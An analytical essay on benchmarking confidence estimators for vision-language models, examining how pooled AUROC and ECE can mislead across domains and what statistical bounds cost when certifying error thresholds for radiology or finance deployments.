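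Correcting for base accuracy should recover much of the calibration lost under this kind of shift, but it would not recover the larger loss between GQA and either version of MMMU-Pro, where AUROC falls by 10 to 19 points for these four probes.

### Open-ended dialogue

LLaVA-in-the-Wild has 60 open-ended questions about only 24 images, so its results support almost no conclusion. The published comparison for Qwen3-VL-8B uses 56 of the questions, of which the model answered 26 correctly. BICR's AUROC is 77.9%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. P(True) has 82.8%, InternalInspector 73.6% and P(I Know) 70.9%, so the data can't establish which is best. The true margins are probably wider, since several questions share an image. Narrowing them to 3 points would take about 1,000 questions.

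ECE is no more informative. On 56 answers, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated estimator an ECE of about 0.13 if its scores were spread evenly over the ten bins. The lowest published value for Qwen3-VL-8B is 0.128, from InternalInspector, which could reflect near-perfect calibration or a substantial error hidden by noise.

The 64-token answer limit is a problem that more questions would not fix. Some questions ask for a detailed description or several steps of reasoning, and GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, but the tested models' answers averaged 30 to 42 words. The judge may therefore have marked accurate descriptions wrong because they left out details or stopped mid-sentence. Predicting these cases would not help someone using an assistant without that limit.

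VLCB also has no multi-turn dialogues, so it doesn't test whether an estimator can judge answers that follow logically from an earlier mistake. In a real dialogue about a chart, for example, a misread date in the first answer can carry over into later ones.

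## Whether pooled scores measure transfer

The main evidence for BICR is a set of pooled scores. For each VLM, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compute every metric once over all the VLCB test questions, then average the results over the five VLMs. BICR scores best of the eight estimators on all four main metrics, with an ECE of 0.071, a Brier score of 0.184, an AUCPR of 87.5% and an AUROC of 78.6%.

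However, about 71% of those questions come from GQA and POPE, so an estimator could do well on everyday photographs, fail on scans and charts, and still have a good pooled score.

The paper therefore also reports an average that gives equal weight to six datasets, leaving out LLaVA-in-the-Wild, which has fewer than 100 questions. The table compares the two averages for five of the estimators. Its third column, calculated from the published results, averages only the four unfamiliar datasets (one medical, one financial and two exam).

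| | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, equal weight | AUROC, four unfamiliar sets | ECE, pooled | ECE, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | **78.6%** | 68.1% | 62.1% | **0.071** | **0.138** |
| P(I Know) | 76.6% | **68.4%** | 62.5% | 0.093 | 0.213 |
| InternalInspector | 74.8% | 63.0% | 57.6% | 0.083 | 0.180 |
| SAPLMA | 72.9% | 65.7% | 60.5% | 0.122 | 0.229 |
| P(True) | 55.7% | 65.6% | **69.7%** | 0.380 | 0.411 |

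With equal weights, P(I Know) has a slightly higher AUROC than BICR, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). BICR's calibration lead over InternalInspector, the next best, grows from 0.012 to 0.042. P(True) has the lowest pooled AUROC of all eight estimators but the highest on the four unfamiliar sets. Part of that lead may come from detecting unfinished answers.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues report the pooled score for comparability with earlier work. They add the equal-weight average because the models' accuracy varies widely between datasets. Comparing the two helps separate overall performance from robustness across domains. This is good practice, but they use pooled figures in the abstract and the main results table, and show the reversal on AUROC only in an appendix.

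According to the appendix, the reversal occurs because BICR's AUROC lead is largest on GQA and POPE, which dominate the pooled score. But averaged over the five models, BICR is 0.4 points ahead of P(I Know) on GQA and 0.4 points behind it on POPE, so its pooled lead of 2.1 points over P(I Know) must come from somewhere else.

### Ranking within and between datasets

Pooling models raised P(True)'s AUROC on the Chinese financial questions, and pooling datasets affects AUROC in the same way. An estimator can rank many correct answers above incorrect ones just by identifying which dataset each question comes from.

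Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about photographs and 40 of 100 about medical scans. An estimator gives every photograph answer a score of 0.8 and every scan answer a score of 0.4. Within each dataset all the scores tie, so AUROC is 50%. Pooling the datasets gives 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers, which make 9,600 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Credit |
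|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 1,600 | 800 (ties) |
| Scans | Scans | 2,400 | 1,200 (ties) |
| Photographs | Scans | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Scans | Photographs | 800 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 71% (6,800 of 9,600 right-wrong pairs), although the estimator doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

Pooling can also lower an estimator's AUROC. Suppose another estimator has an AUROC of 70% within each dataset but gives every scan answer a higher score than every photograph answer. It gets 2,800 from the pairs within a dataset and 800 from the rest, so its pooled AUROC is 37.5%, worse than guessing.

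*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, gives a general formula for pooled AUROC:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In that study a group is a set of attempts at one problem, but the formula also applies when each group is a dataset.

This is a known problem in medical imaging. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated a classifier with an AUROC of 0.70 on each of two datasets. Positive cases made up 20% of the first dataset and 80% of the second, and the classifier's scores were higher overall on the second. The AUROC on the combined data was 0.85.

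The effect can be much larger when the groups are small. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested predictors of whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would fail. Predictors that used the record of the attempt had pooled AUROCs of 73% to 75%, but only 50% to 54% among attempts at the same task. A predictor that used only a description of the task had a pooled AUROC of 83%.

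### Where BICR's lead comes from

For Qwen3-VL-8B, BICR has a pooled AUROC of 80.1% and P(I Know) has 77.2%. Averaging the AUROCs for each dataset, weighted by dataset size, gives about 76% for both estimators.

The formula above allows a more exact comparison. In about 24% of this model's correct–incorrect pairs, both answers come from the same dataset. Weighting each dataset's AUROC by its number of pairs gives the within-dataset part, and subtraction gives the between-dataset part. The last row of the table is for a score based only on the model's base accuracy on each dataset.

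| Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROC | Pooled | Average weighted by size | Within datasets | Between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 80.1% | 75.9% | 77% | 81% |
| InternalInspector | 79.6% | 74.2% | 76% | 81% |
| P(I Know) | 77.2% | 76.0% | 77% | 77% |
| SAPLMA | 74.2% | 74.7% | 77% | 73% |
| P(True) | 54.6% | 60.7% | 60% | 53% |
| Base accuracy only | 70% | 50% | 50% | 77% |

BICR, P(I Know) and SAPLMA rank answers equally well within datasets. Their pooled scores differ by up to six points because BICR is better at assigning lower confidence to answers from harder datasets. InternalInspector ranks answers slightly less well within datasets than P(I Know) but has a higher pooled score. The score that uses only base accuracy beats four of the eight estimators on pooled AUROC, including all three self-report methods.

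The other models show the same pattern. On each of the five, the within-dataset difference between BICR and P(I Know) is at most about 0.4 points in either direction, and the average is about 0.1 in BICR's favour. The 2.1 points of AUROC that BICR's extra loss terms seem to add therefore come almost entirely from comparisons between datasets.

P(True) shows the opposite pattern on Qwen3-VL-8B, with an AUROC of 54.6% pooled and 65.7% with equal weights. About half of this gap is because GQA and POPE, where P(True) ranks answers poorly, have more weight in the pooled score. The other half comes from comparisons between datasets, where P(True) is barely better than guessing. It gives many correct POPE answers low scores, so they rank below wrong answers about exams and scans.

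Even the within-dataset column mostly reflects everyday photographs, because GQA alone supplies 69% of its pairs. A hospital or a bank needs an estimator that can rank answers within one unfamiliar domain. Only about 3% of the pairs in Qwen3-VL-8B's pooled AUROC compare two answers from the same unfamiliar dataset, so the pooled figure barely measures this ability.

### How errors cancel in pooled ECE

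Pooled ECE sorts answers from all datasets into the same bins by score, so overconfidence on one dataset can cancel underconfidence on another.

Suppose an estimator gives a score of 0.8 to 100 answers about photographs, of which 90 are right, and to 100 answers about scans, of which 70 are right. The ECE is 0.10 on each dataset. When the datasets are pooled, the ECE is zero, because 160 of the 200 answers, or 80%, are right. A clinician who relied on the pooled result would expect 20% of the answers about scans to be wrong, when 30% are.

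Pooling can lower ECE in this way but can't raise it above the size-weighted average of the separate values:

pooled ECE ≤ Σ_d (n_d / n) × ECE_d

where n_d is the number of answers from dataset d. The reason is that the pooled gap in each bin is the absolute value of a sum of positive and negative gaps, which can't exceed the sum of their absolute values.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in VLCB's pooled scores, because most estimators are overconfident on the unfamiliar sets but slightly underconfident on POPE. On Gemma-3-27B, SAPLMA has a pooled ECE of 0.046, one of the lowest for that model. The size-weighted average of its ECEs on the individual sets is 0.081, and its ECE on medical questions alone is 0.202.

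The next table gives four versions of ECE for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column excludes LLaVA-in-the-Wild.

| Qwen3-VL-8B, ECE | Pooled | Average weighted by size | Equal weight | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternalInspector | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.197 (10-option exam) |
| P(I Know) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.179 | 0.415 (10-option exam) |
| BICR | 0.089 | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.137 (financial charts) |
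| SAPLMA | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.401 (10-option exam) |

Cancellation explains only part of the difference between the pooled and worst values. P(I Know) looks better calibrated than BICR in the pooled column mainly because it does well on GQA, which has seven times as many questions as the ten-option exam set. The ECE of P(I Know) on its worst dataset is three times BICR's.

A stricter requirement, called multicalibration, rules out this kind of cancellation. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) defines it as calibration at every score level within every group on a chosen list, where groups may overlap. Ordinary calibration is the special case with a single group that contains everything. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medicine as one example of a prompt topic. A score multicalibrated across such topics would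 be reliable on average for medical questions, as well as for all questions together. But someone has to choose the groups, and checking multicalibration requires graded answers from each group.

### When pooling is appropriate

Pooled scores suit a service that receives many kinds of questions. If an assistant handles photographs, scans and charts, and its reviewers can check 500 answers a day, they should check the answers most likely to be wrong, whatever the domain. They need confidence scores that are comparable between domains, and BICR's are more comparable than P(I Know)'s. BICR also needs no graded scans or charts, whereas the score based on base accuracy requires graded answers from every domain.

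*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) argues that a method can get a high pooled AUROC by ranking the easiest examples first, with no deeper ability to model confidence. It therefore uses an unweighted average over the parts of its test data as the main result and reports pooled figures only for completeness. The unweighted average is the right choice for comparing how well methods detect errors, but it undervalues ranking between domains, which matters for a service with mixed traffic.

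However, VLCB's pooled score is only appropriate for a service with a similar mix of questions, 41% of them like GQA's and 30% like POPE's. Few services are likely to have that mix. The Brier score is easy to adapt to another mix, because the pooled score is exactly the average of the per-dataset scores, weighted by dataset size. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a service whose questions were half like GQA's and half medical would have a Brier score of about 0.22 with BICR and 0.21 with InternalInspector, if the published results held for its questions. Per-dataset ECEs give only an upper limit on the ECE for a new mix. Per-dataset AUROCs aren't enough to calculate a pooled AUROC, which also depends on comparisons between datasets.

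For a tool with a single purpose, only the results from its own domain matter. A radiology department never has to decide whether an answer about a scan is more reliable than one about a horse. If it chose an estimator by pooled AUROC, its choice would depend partly on how well each estimator makes such comparisons.

The equal-weight average doesn't match any real traffic either. It still gives GQA and POPE a third of the weight, and it gives another third to the two versions of MMMU-Pro, although they share a pool of questions. Each question in MME-Finance counts 14 times as much as one in GQA, so sampling error in the small datasets affects the result more. The average is a useful check on the pooled score, but it can't replace the separate results.

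### What to report

A benchmark paper should report results for each domain in its main text and identify the worst one. VLCB publishes nearly everything needed for this, but readers have to find it in long appendix tables. The worst result matters because a user in a new domain can't assume that domain will behave like the average. As a precedent, *MCGrad* (2025) describes a measure of multicalibration error based on the maximum over groups rather than the average.

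The maximum error is sensitive to noise, since the smallest dataset can have the largest error by chance. *MCGrad* scales each group's error so that the maximum reflects the strength of the statistical evidence. It is simpler to set a minimum number of questions, as VLCB does for its equal-weight average, and give a margin of error for each result.

Each result should also come with the model's base accuracy. Readers need it to compare a Brier score with that of a constant confidence value, and to see whether poor calibration could be due to a change in accuracy alone. Accuracy affects the precision of the AUROC, which depends heavily on how many answers fall in the rarer class. DeepSeek-VL2 answers only 185 of the 1,725 ten-option exam questions correctly, so the AUROC of an estimator that guessed at random would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. If half the answers were correct,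 the margin would be 2.7 points. Papers should therefore report the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, not just the total.

Even a single dataset pools different kinds of question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared several reasoning attempts at each question and found that one measure of certainty had an AUROC of 80% for pairs of attempts at different questions, but only 58% for pairs at the same question. VLCB has only one answer per question for each model, so it doesn't allow that comparison, but it could break down its financial results by task. A paper that also gives one overall figure should state the mix of questions behind it and publish the score and grade for every answer, so that readers can recalculate the figure for their own mix. Readers could also use this information to check whether a pooled safe yield hides a domain where the error rate exceeds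 the budget.

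## Whether a threshold can carry an error guarantee to a new domain

A reviewer who wants to accept answers unchecked needs to know the error rate among the answers above a threshold. People sometimes call any of the following a guarantee, although only the last one is:

- A benchmark average, such as an ECE of 0.07, describes the scores over a whole test set. It doesn't limit the error rate above any particular threshold.
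- A threshold that met an error budget on test data shows that, say, 4% of the accepted answers in that sample were wrong. The next sample could be worse.
- A statistical bound states that the error rate on future questions is at most 5%, for instance, and comes from a procedure that gives a false bound at most one time in twenty. It holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the graded ones.

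Guaranteeing a threshold's error rate in a new domain requires graded answers from that domain. Methods that do without them, such as weighted forms of conformal prediction, rely on assumptions that are unlikely to hold when the domain changes from photographs to charts.

### Calibration on financial questions

In their financial study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that trained probes are valuable more for their calibration than for their ranking. The table shows ECE over the combined answers of all five VLMs and, in brackets, the share of wrong answers that score above 0.8. The last row, which is not in the study, is for an estimator that scores every answer 0.5.

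| | FinMME | FinChart-Bench | MME-Finance, English | MME-Finance, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.349 (46%) | 0.285 (35%) | 0.325 (47%) | 0.353 (40%) |
| Self-Probing | 0.501 (87%) | 0.348 (94%) | 0.491 (91%) | 0.581 (89%) |
| Prompt Ensembles | 0.421 (63%) | 0.248 (57%) | 0.373 (53%) | 0.460 (53%) |
| SAPLMA | 0.284 (34%) | 0.119 (32%) | 0.175 (14%) | 0.297 (22%) |
| CCPS | 0.346 (41%) | 0.195 (41%) | 0.306 (44%) | 0.375 (39%) |
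| InternalInspector | 0.230 (9%) | 0.043 (6%) | 0.124 (4%) | 0.180 (1%) |
| BICR | 0.086 (4%) | 0.149 (12%) | 0.138 (7%) | 0.137 (2%) |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.082 (0%) | 0.108 (0%) | 0.052 (0%) | 0.155 (0%) |

The self-report methods are badly overconfident, with ECEs from 0.248 to 0.581. BICR's ECE ranges from 0.086 to 0.149 and InternalInspector's from 0.043 to 0.230. One of these two has the lowest ECE of the seven estimators in every condition, and the study concludes that they are the only estimators with scores reliable enough to threshold. Training alone doesn't ensure good calibration, since CCPS, which is trained, has a higher ECE than P(True) on the Chinese questions.

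The conclusion looks too generous when the estimators are compared with a constant score. Assigning 0.5 to every answer would give a lower ECE than any of the seven estimators on FinMME and the English questions. On both versions of MME-Finance, every estimator has a worse Brier score than a constant equal to the base accuracy.

The figures in brackets give the share of errors that receive high scores, which is different from the error rate among high-scoring answers. Only 0.7% of InternalInspector's errors on the Chinese questions score above 0.8, but its AUROC there is 51%, close to chance, so correct answers may reach that score just as rarely. If they do, about two-thirds of the answers above 0.8 are wrong, the same share as in the whole set.

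### How many answers could a reviewer accept?

The study also reports safe yield at budgets of 5% and 20%. On FinChart-Bench, where the models are most accurate, the results vary enormously.

| FinChart-Bench, safe yield at 5% / 20% | Base accuracy | InternalInspector | P(True) | BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.5% | 49.6% / 94.4% | 1.9% / 72.0% | 20.9% / 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.2% | 0% / 18.1% | 35.5% / 72.7% | 0.5% / 16.7% |
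| Gemma-3-27B | 71.5% | 3.8% / 65.5% | 14.3% / 59.8% | 12.1% / 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.9% | 0% / 1.1% | 0% / 1.6% | 0% / 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 37.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.8% / 4.5% |
| All five, one threshold | 60.8% | 0% / 1.0% | 0.6% / 38.7% | 0.3% / 4.4% |

InternalInspector's 94.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B is due in large part to the model. Accepting every answer would already give an error rate of 23.5%, so the estimator only has to reject a small group of answers with many errors. It does this well, since about four in five of the answers it rejects are wrong.

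InternalInspector's yield drops to 1.0% when all five models share one threshold, because wrong answers from the weaker models score as high as right answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. An office that uses a single model can avoid this problem by setting a threshold for that model.

A 5% error budget allows few answers to be accepted. The study reports yields for three estimators on 20 combinations of model and condition. At 5%, 42 of the 60 yields are zero, including all those on the Chinese questions, and only seven exceed 10%. Even at 20%, the yield on the Chinese questions is zero with all three estimators for LLaVA-NeXT-13B, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma-3-27B.

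Khanmohammadi and colleagues compare these yields with a baseline, the softmax probability that the model already assigns to its own answer. With the five models pooled and a 20% budget, the baseline accepts 39.2% of the FinChart-Bench answers, and no estimator accepts more. On FinMME, BICR accepts 9.0% and the baseline about 0.3%. On the English questions, P(True) accepts 21.1% and the baseline about 4%. These gains may come partly from giving weaker models lower scores, which wouldn't help an office that uses only one model.

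### Calibration or ranking?

On the English questions, P(True) accepts 21.1% of the pooled answers at a 20% budget, while BICR accepts none, even though BICR is better calibrated (an ECE of 0.138, compared with 0.325 for P(True)). These results contradict the study's own claim that only calibration supports deferral (sending uncertain answers to a person).

The reason is that a threshold chosen with graded answers depends only on the order of the scores, as with the overconfident score in the ten-answer example. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, made this point about softmax scores, which they used to rank answers without treating the scores as probabilities. Khanmohammadi and colleagues partly concede it, noting that their comparison with the softmax baseline rewards ranking and ignores calibration.

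Calibration has to hold in the new domain when someone fixes a threshold in advance, without graded answers. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested this on medical images in *Adapt or Calibrate?*. They used the same five VLMs and GQA-trained probes as VLCB, with three question sets: SLAKE (radiology), GMAI-MMBench (many specialties) and PATH-VQA (pathology). They accepted every answer that BICR or InternalInspector scored at 0.8 or higher, which should keep errors at or below 20% if the scores are calibrated. Among the 28 cases with any accepted answers, the error rate for those answers was above 20% in 12 cases and was 72% in one of them.

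A low average ECE didn't prevent these failures. On SLAKE, InternalInspector has a pooled ECE of 0.031, yet 39% of the LLaVA-NeXT-13B answers it scored at 0.8 or higher were wrong. A fixed cut-off can also be too strict. For Qwen3-VL-8B on SLAKE, a cut-off of 0.8 on BICR's scores accepted 15% of the answers, 2.5% of which were wrong, although a threshold based on graded answers could safely accept 54%.

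Even perfect calibration doesn't help a reviewer if the scores don't rank correct answers above wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked Google's MedGemma-27B to classify 10,004 images of bowel tissue and state its confidence. It gave the same confidence for 96% of them, and AUROC was 49.9%, about chance. Calibrating these scores would make them nearly constant.

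AUROC doesn't show how many answers a reviewer can accept under a strict error budget either, because that depends on the answers with the highest scores. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and a simple measure of token entropy have almost the same pooled AUROC (62.7% and 62.5%). Under a 20% error budget enforced with a statistical bound, a reviewer can accept 7.1% of the answers using token entropy but only 2.1% using BICR.

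The financial study gives another reason to trust a thresholded BICR score: BICR lowers its confidence when the model answers without using the figure. The medical study doesn't support this. It replaced each GMAI-MMBench image with three unrelated photographs and looked at the answers that never changed. Only P(True) scored these answers significantly lower than the same model's other answers. BICR didn't, even after retraining on medical questions.

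### Why the reported yields are upper estimates

The financial study picks each threshold using the graded test answers, but a real user has to choose one before knowing which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would set the threshold on a separate sample drawn from the target domain.

In the medical study, each threshold was the most permissive one that kept the error rate within 20% on a sample of graded questions. When these thresholds were applied to new questions from the same dataset, the error rate exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With a statistical bound, it exceeded 20% in one of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%.

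Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, found a similar result for claims about whether an object appears in a photograph. Thresholds that only just met the budget on the calibration data failed to meet it on new data in 47% to 55% of random splits.

A failure rate near one half is to be expected, because the most permissive threshold that passes has an error rate just under the budget on the sample, and its true error rate is about as likely to be above the budget as below it. Trying many thresholds makes this worse, because some pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that meeting a budget on the calibration data doesn't justify a claim about future data.

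The error rate is especially uncertain when the yield is small. InternalInspector's 5% yield for Qwen3-VL-8B on the English financial questions is 4.0%, or about 47 answers if the set has 1,171 questions. The 5% limit allows at most two errors among them. With two errors in 47 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, even if the threshold had been fixed in advance.

### What a real bound costs

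Suppose a team fixes one threshold beforehand and grades m randomly chosen answers that clear it, of which k are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact upper bound b on the true error rate, which solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from m, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is false, often 5%. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. If there are no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. If b and δ are both 5%, m is log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4, so the team needs 59 accepted answers.

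| Errors among the graded answers | Answers needed for a 5% limit | For a 10% limit | For a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 | 14 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 | 22 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 | 30 |
| 3 | 153 | 76 | 37 |

These numbers count only accepted answers. If the threshold accepts 20% of the workload, the team needs about 300 questions to get 59 accepted answers. The estimator can score all 300 first, so the team has to grade only the 59.

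A sample of 59 is the minimum, and a safe threshold can easily fail the test at that size. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of no errors in 59 answers is only 55%. If the team instead grades 153 answers and allows up to three errors, the same threshold would pass 93% of the time. The team has to choose the sample size in advance, because grading more answers after each failure until the test passes would invalidate the bound.

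**Testing several thresholds requires more graded answers.** If each of ten unsafe thresholds has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 50%. The usual correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tested. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep that number small with a binary search. They sort the answers by score and test a threshold in the middle, then move to a more permissive one if it passes or a stricter one if it fails. With m graded answers, this takes about log₂ m tests, each at δ / log₂ m. For 1,000 answers, that is ten tests at 0.5%, and certifying a 5% error limit requires at least 104 accepted answers with no errors. Testing a hundred thresholds would require 149. The team can also choose a threshold with one part of its sample and test only that threshold on the rest, which brings the minimum back to 59.

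Geifman and El-Yaniv showed that such bounds can be useful when the model is strong. Their image classifier had 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and they used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold. With δ at 0.1% and an error limit of 1%, the classifier accepted 79% of new images and misclassified 0.9% of those. The new images came from the same dataset, so this test provides no evidence about other domains.

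### Certified thresholds for medical questions

The VLMs in VLCB are much less accurate than that classifier, and bounds on their errors allow far fewer of their answers to be accepted. In the medical study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used half of each dataset to certify a threshold, which means using a statistical bound to show that it meets the budget. The table gives the share of test answers above the certified threshold at a 20% budget, for the best of four estimators that had seen no medical labels. Base accuracy is in brackets.

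| | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 47.8% (72.3%) | 26.0% (60.9%) | 0% (43.5%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.6% (68.4%) | 25.2% (54.6%) | 0% (46.8%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.7% (64.6%) | 6.3% (48.9%) | 0% (44.9%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 5.0% (51.8%) | 0% (37.0%) | 0% (31.5%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0% (47.5%) | 0% (35.1%) | 0% (30.8%) |

A probe trained on photographs can therefore support an error guarantee in radiology if a hospital has about a thousand graded questions and tolerates one error in five. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of four estimators, and a strict guarantee would also have to correct for that selection.

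The study certified no threshold at a 5% error budget in any of 462 attempts, including those with retrained probes. This is partly because it corrects for testing 100 thresholds and uses a slightly looser bound than the exact one, so a threshold needs at least 168 accepted answers with no errors. On SLAKE, the model would have to answer all of the top-scoring 16% of calibration questions correctly. Xu and colleagues could certify a 5% limit for claims about objects in photographs, but only by rejecting 86% of the claims.

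The guarantee also depends on what counts as one independent observation. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about 180 images. The study's main results cover new questions about those same images, but a hospital needs a guarantee for new images. When the study treated each image as one observation and applied a single threshold to all five models, no estimator without medical training could certify anything on SLAKE.

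### What a few target labels can do

The most encouraging evidence about small samples comes from older image-text models such as CLIP, which choose a label from a list. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) recalibrated 35 of these models with temperature scaling, and expected calibration error (ECE) stopped improving after 40 to 50 labelled images. Those images came from outside the target domain. Labelled photographs, for example, improved calibration on drawings, and computer-generated images cut average ECE on drawings from 0.17 to 0.07.

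Temperature scaling fits only one number, which explains why so few labeled examples are enough. But the study covers object recognition, where the model gives a probability to every label, and leaves models that generate text, such as LLaVA, to later work. It also measures average calibration, which doesn't bound errors above a threshold. With 50 graded answers, even an estimate of the model's overall accuracy has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

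For VLMs that generate answers, Byun and colleagues found that flexible recalibration works about as well as Platt scaling. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.029 on closed-ended medical questions and 0.035 on open-ended ones. They fitted it on questions from the same pool as the test questions.

Recalibration can't increase the safe yield of a single model, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged (isotonic regression can at most create ties), so labels used for it can be wasted. In the medical study, using half of 1,000 SLAKE labels for Platt scaling helped only when all five models shared a threshold. In that case, it put their scores on a common scale and raised BICR's certified share from 6.8% to 15.0%. Using the same half to retrain BICR on medical questions raised the share to 37.6%.

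Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested whether a threshold transfers between datasets. They gave three small language models text-only questions and set a 10% error budget. A threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark, let Llama-3.1-8B answer 29% of the questions in ARC Challenge, an easier set of science questions. A threshold set on ARC itself allowed about 70%. For the other two models, the MMLU-Pro threshold allowed no ARC answers at all. The MMLU-Pro thresholds were too strict because they were set on harder questions. A threshold set on easy questions and applied to harder ones is likely to be too lenient and exceed the budget.

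The table shows how the accepted share grows with the number of graded questions from the target dataset. The last two columns come from the medical study and use BICR with a 20% budget.

| Graded target questions | Llama-3.1-8B on ARC | Qwen3-VL-8B on SLAKE, all labels for the threshold | Qwen3-VL-8B on SLAKE, half for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | – | – |
| 50 | 27.7% | – | – |
| 100 | 55.9% | 0% | 0% |
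| 250 | 68.2% | 29.5% | 0% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 48.7% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | – | 54.1% | 64.9% |

The zero at 25 questions follows from the exact bound, which requires at least 29 answers, all correct, for a 10% error limit. Adding MMLU-Pro questions to the 500 from ARC lowered the accepted share from 70% to 42%, so adding graded answers from the wrong domain can be worse than adding none.

The ARC figures are probably too high. Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of attempts, and about 10% of their trials exceeded the budget instead of the intended 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the missing correction is a more likely cause.

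A team with a few hundred labels and a probe that already ranks answers fairly well is better off using all the labels to set the threshold. Retraining is worthwhile with more labels or when the original probe fails. On PATH-VQA, no sample size was enough to certify a threshold for the original probes, but with 2,500 labels, a retrained BICR let users accept 29% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers.

### Watching for later drift

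A certified threshold can later fail in the same domain if the mix of easy and hard questions changes. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then raised the share of hard questions to one half. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% budget in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. The average error rate was 9.9%, so the safety margin had disappeared, but most of the overruns were probably small. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level prevented them.

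Changing the prompt did more damage. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7% to 20%. A new threshold brought the error rate back to 7%, but the share of answers accepted fell from 67% to 36%. More formal prompt wording had almost no effect. Restructuring the prompt also changed MedGemma's confidence, making it useful for choosing which images to check.

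Improving the estimator also requires a new threshold. Xu and colleagues let a system zoom in on parts of an image when its first score was borderline, which can only raise scores. The system exceeded its error budget in all 300 random splits with the old threshold and in none with a newly certified one. With the new threshold and a 10% budget, it could accept 32% of the claims instead of 23%.

A team can watch for some kinds of drift without grading any answers. When Qwen3-4B's prompt changed, the share of answers scoring above the old threshold fell from 87% to 67%, which would have been an obvious warning. But this share won't change if the model starts making more mistakes at the same scores.

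The guarantee applies to answers above the threshold, but routine review covers only those below it. To detect a rise in the error rate, the team therefore has to grade a random sample of accepted answers. Suppose it checks 100 of them a month and investigates if ten or more are wrong. With a steady error rate of 5%, it would have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate doubled to 10%, it would have only a 55% chance of noticing in a given month, but if the rate rose to 20%, it would almost certainly notice in the first month.
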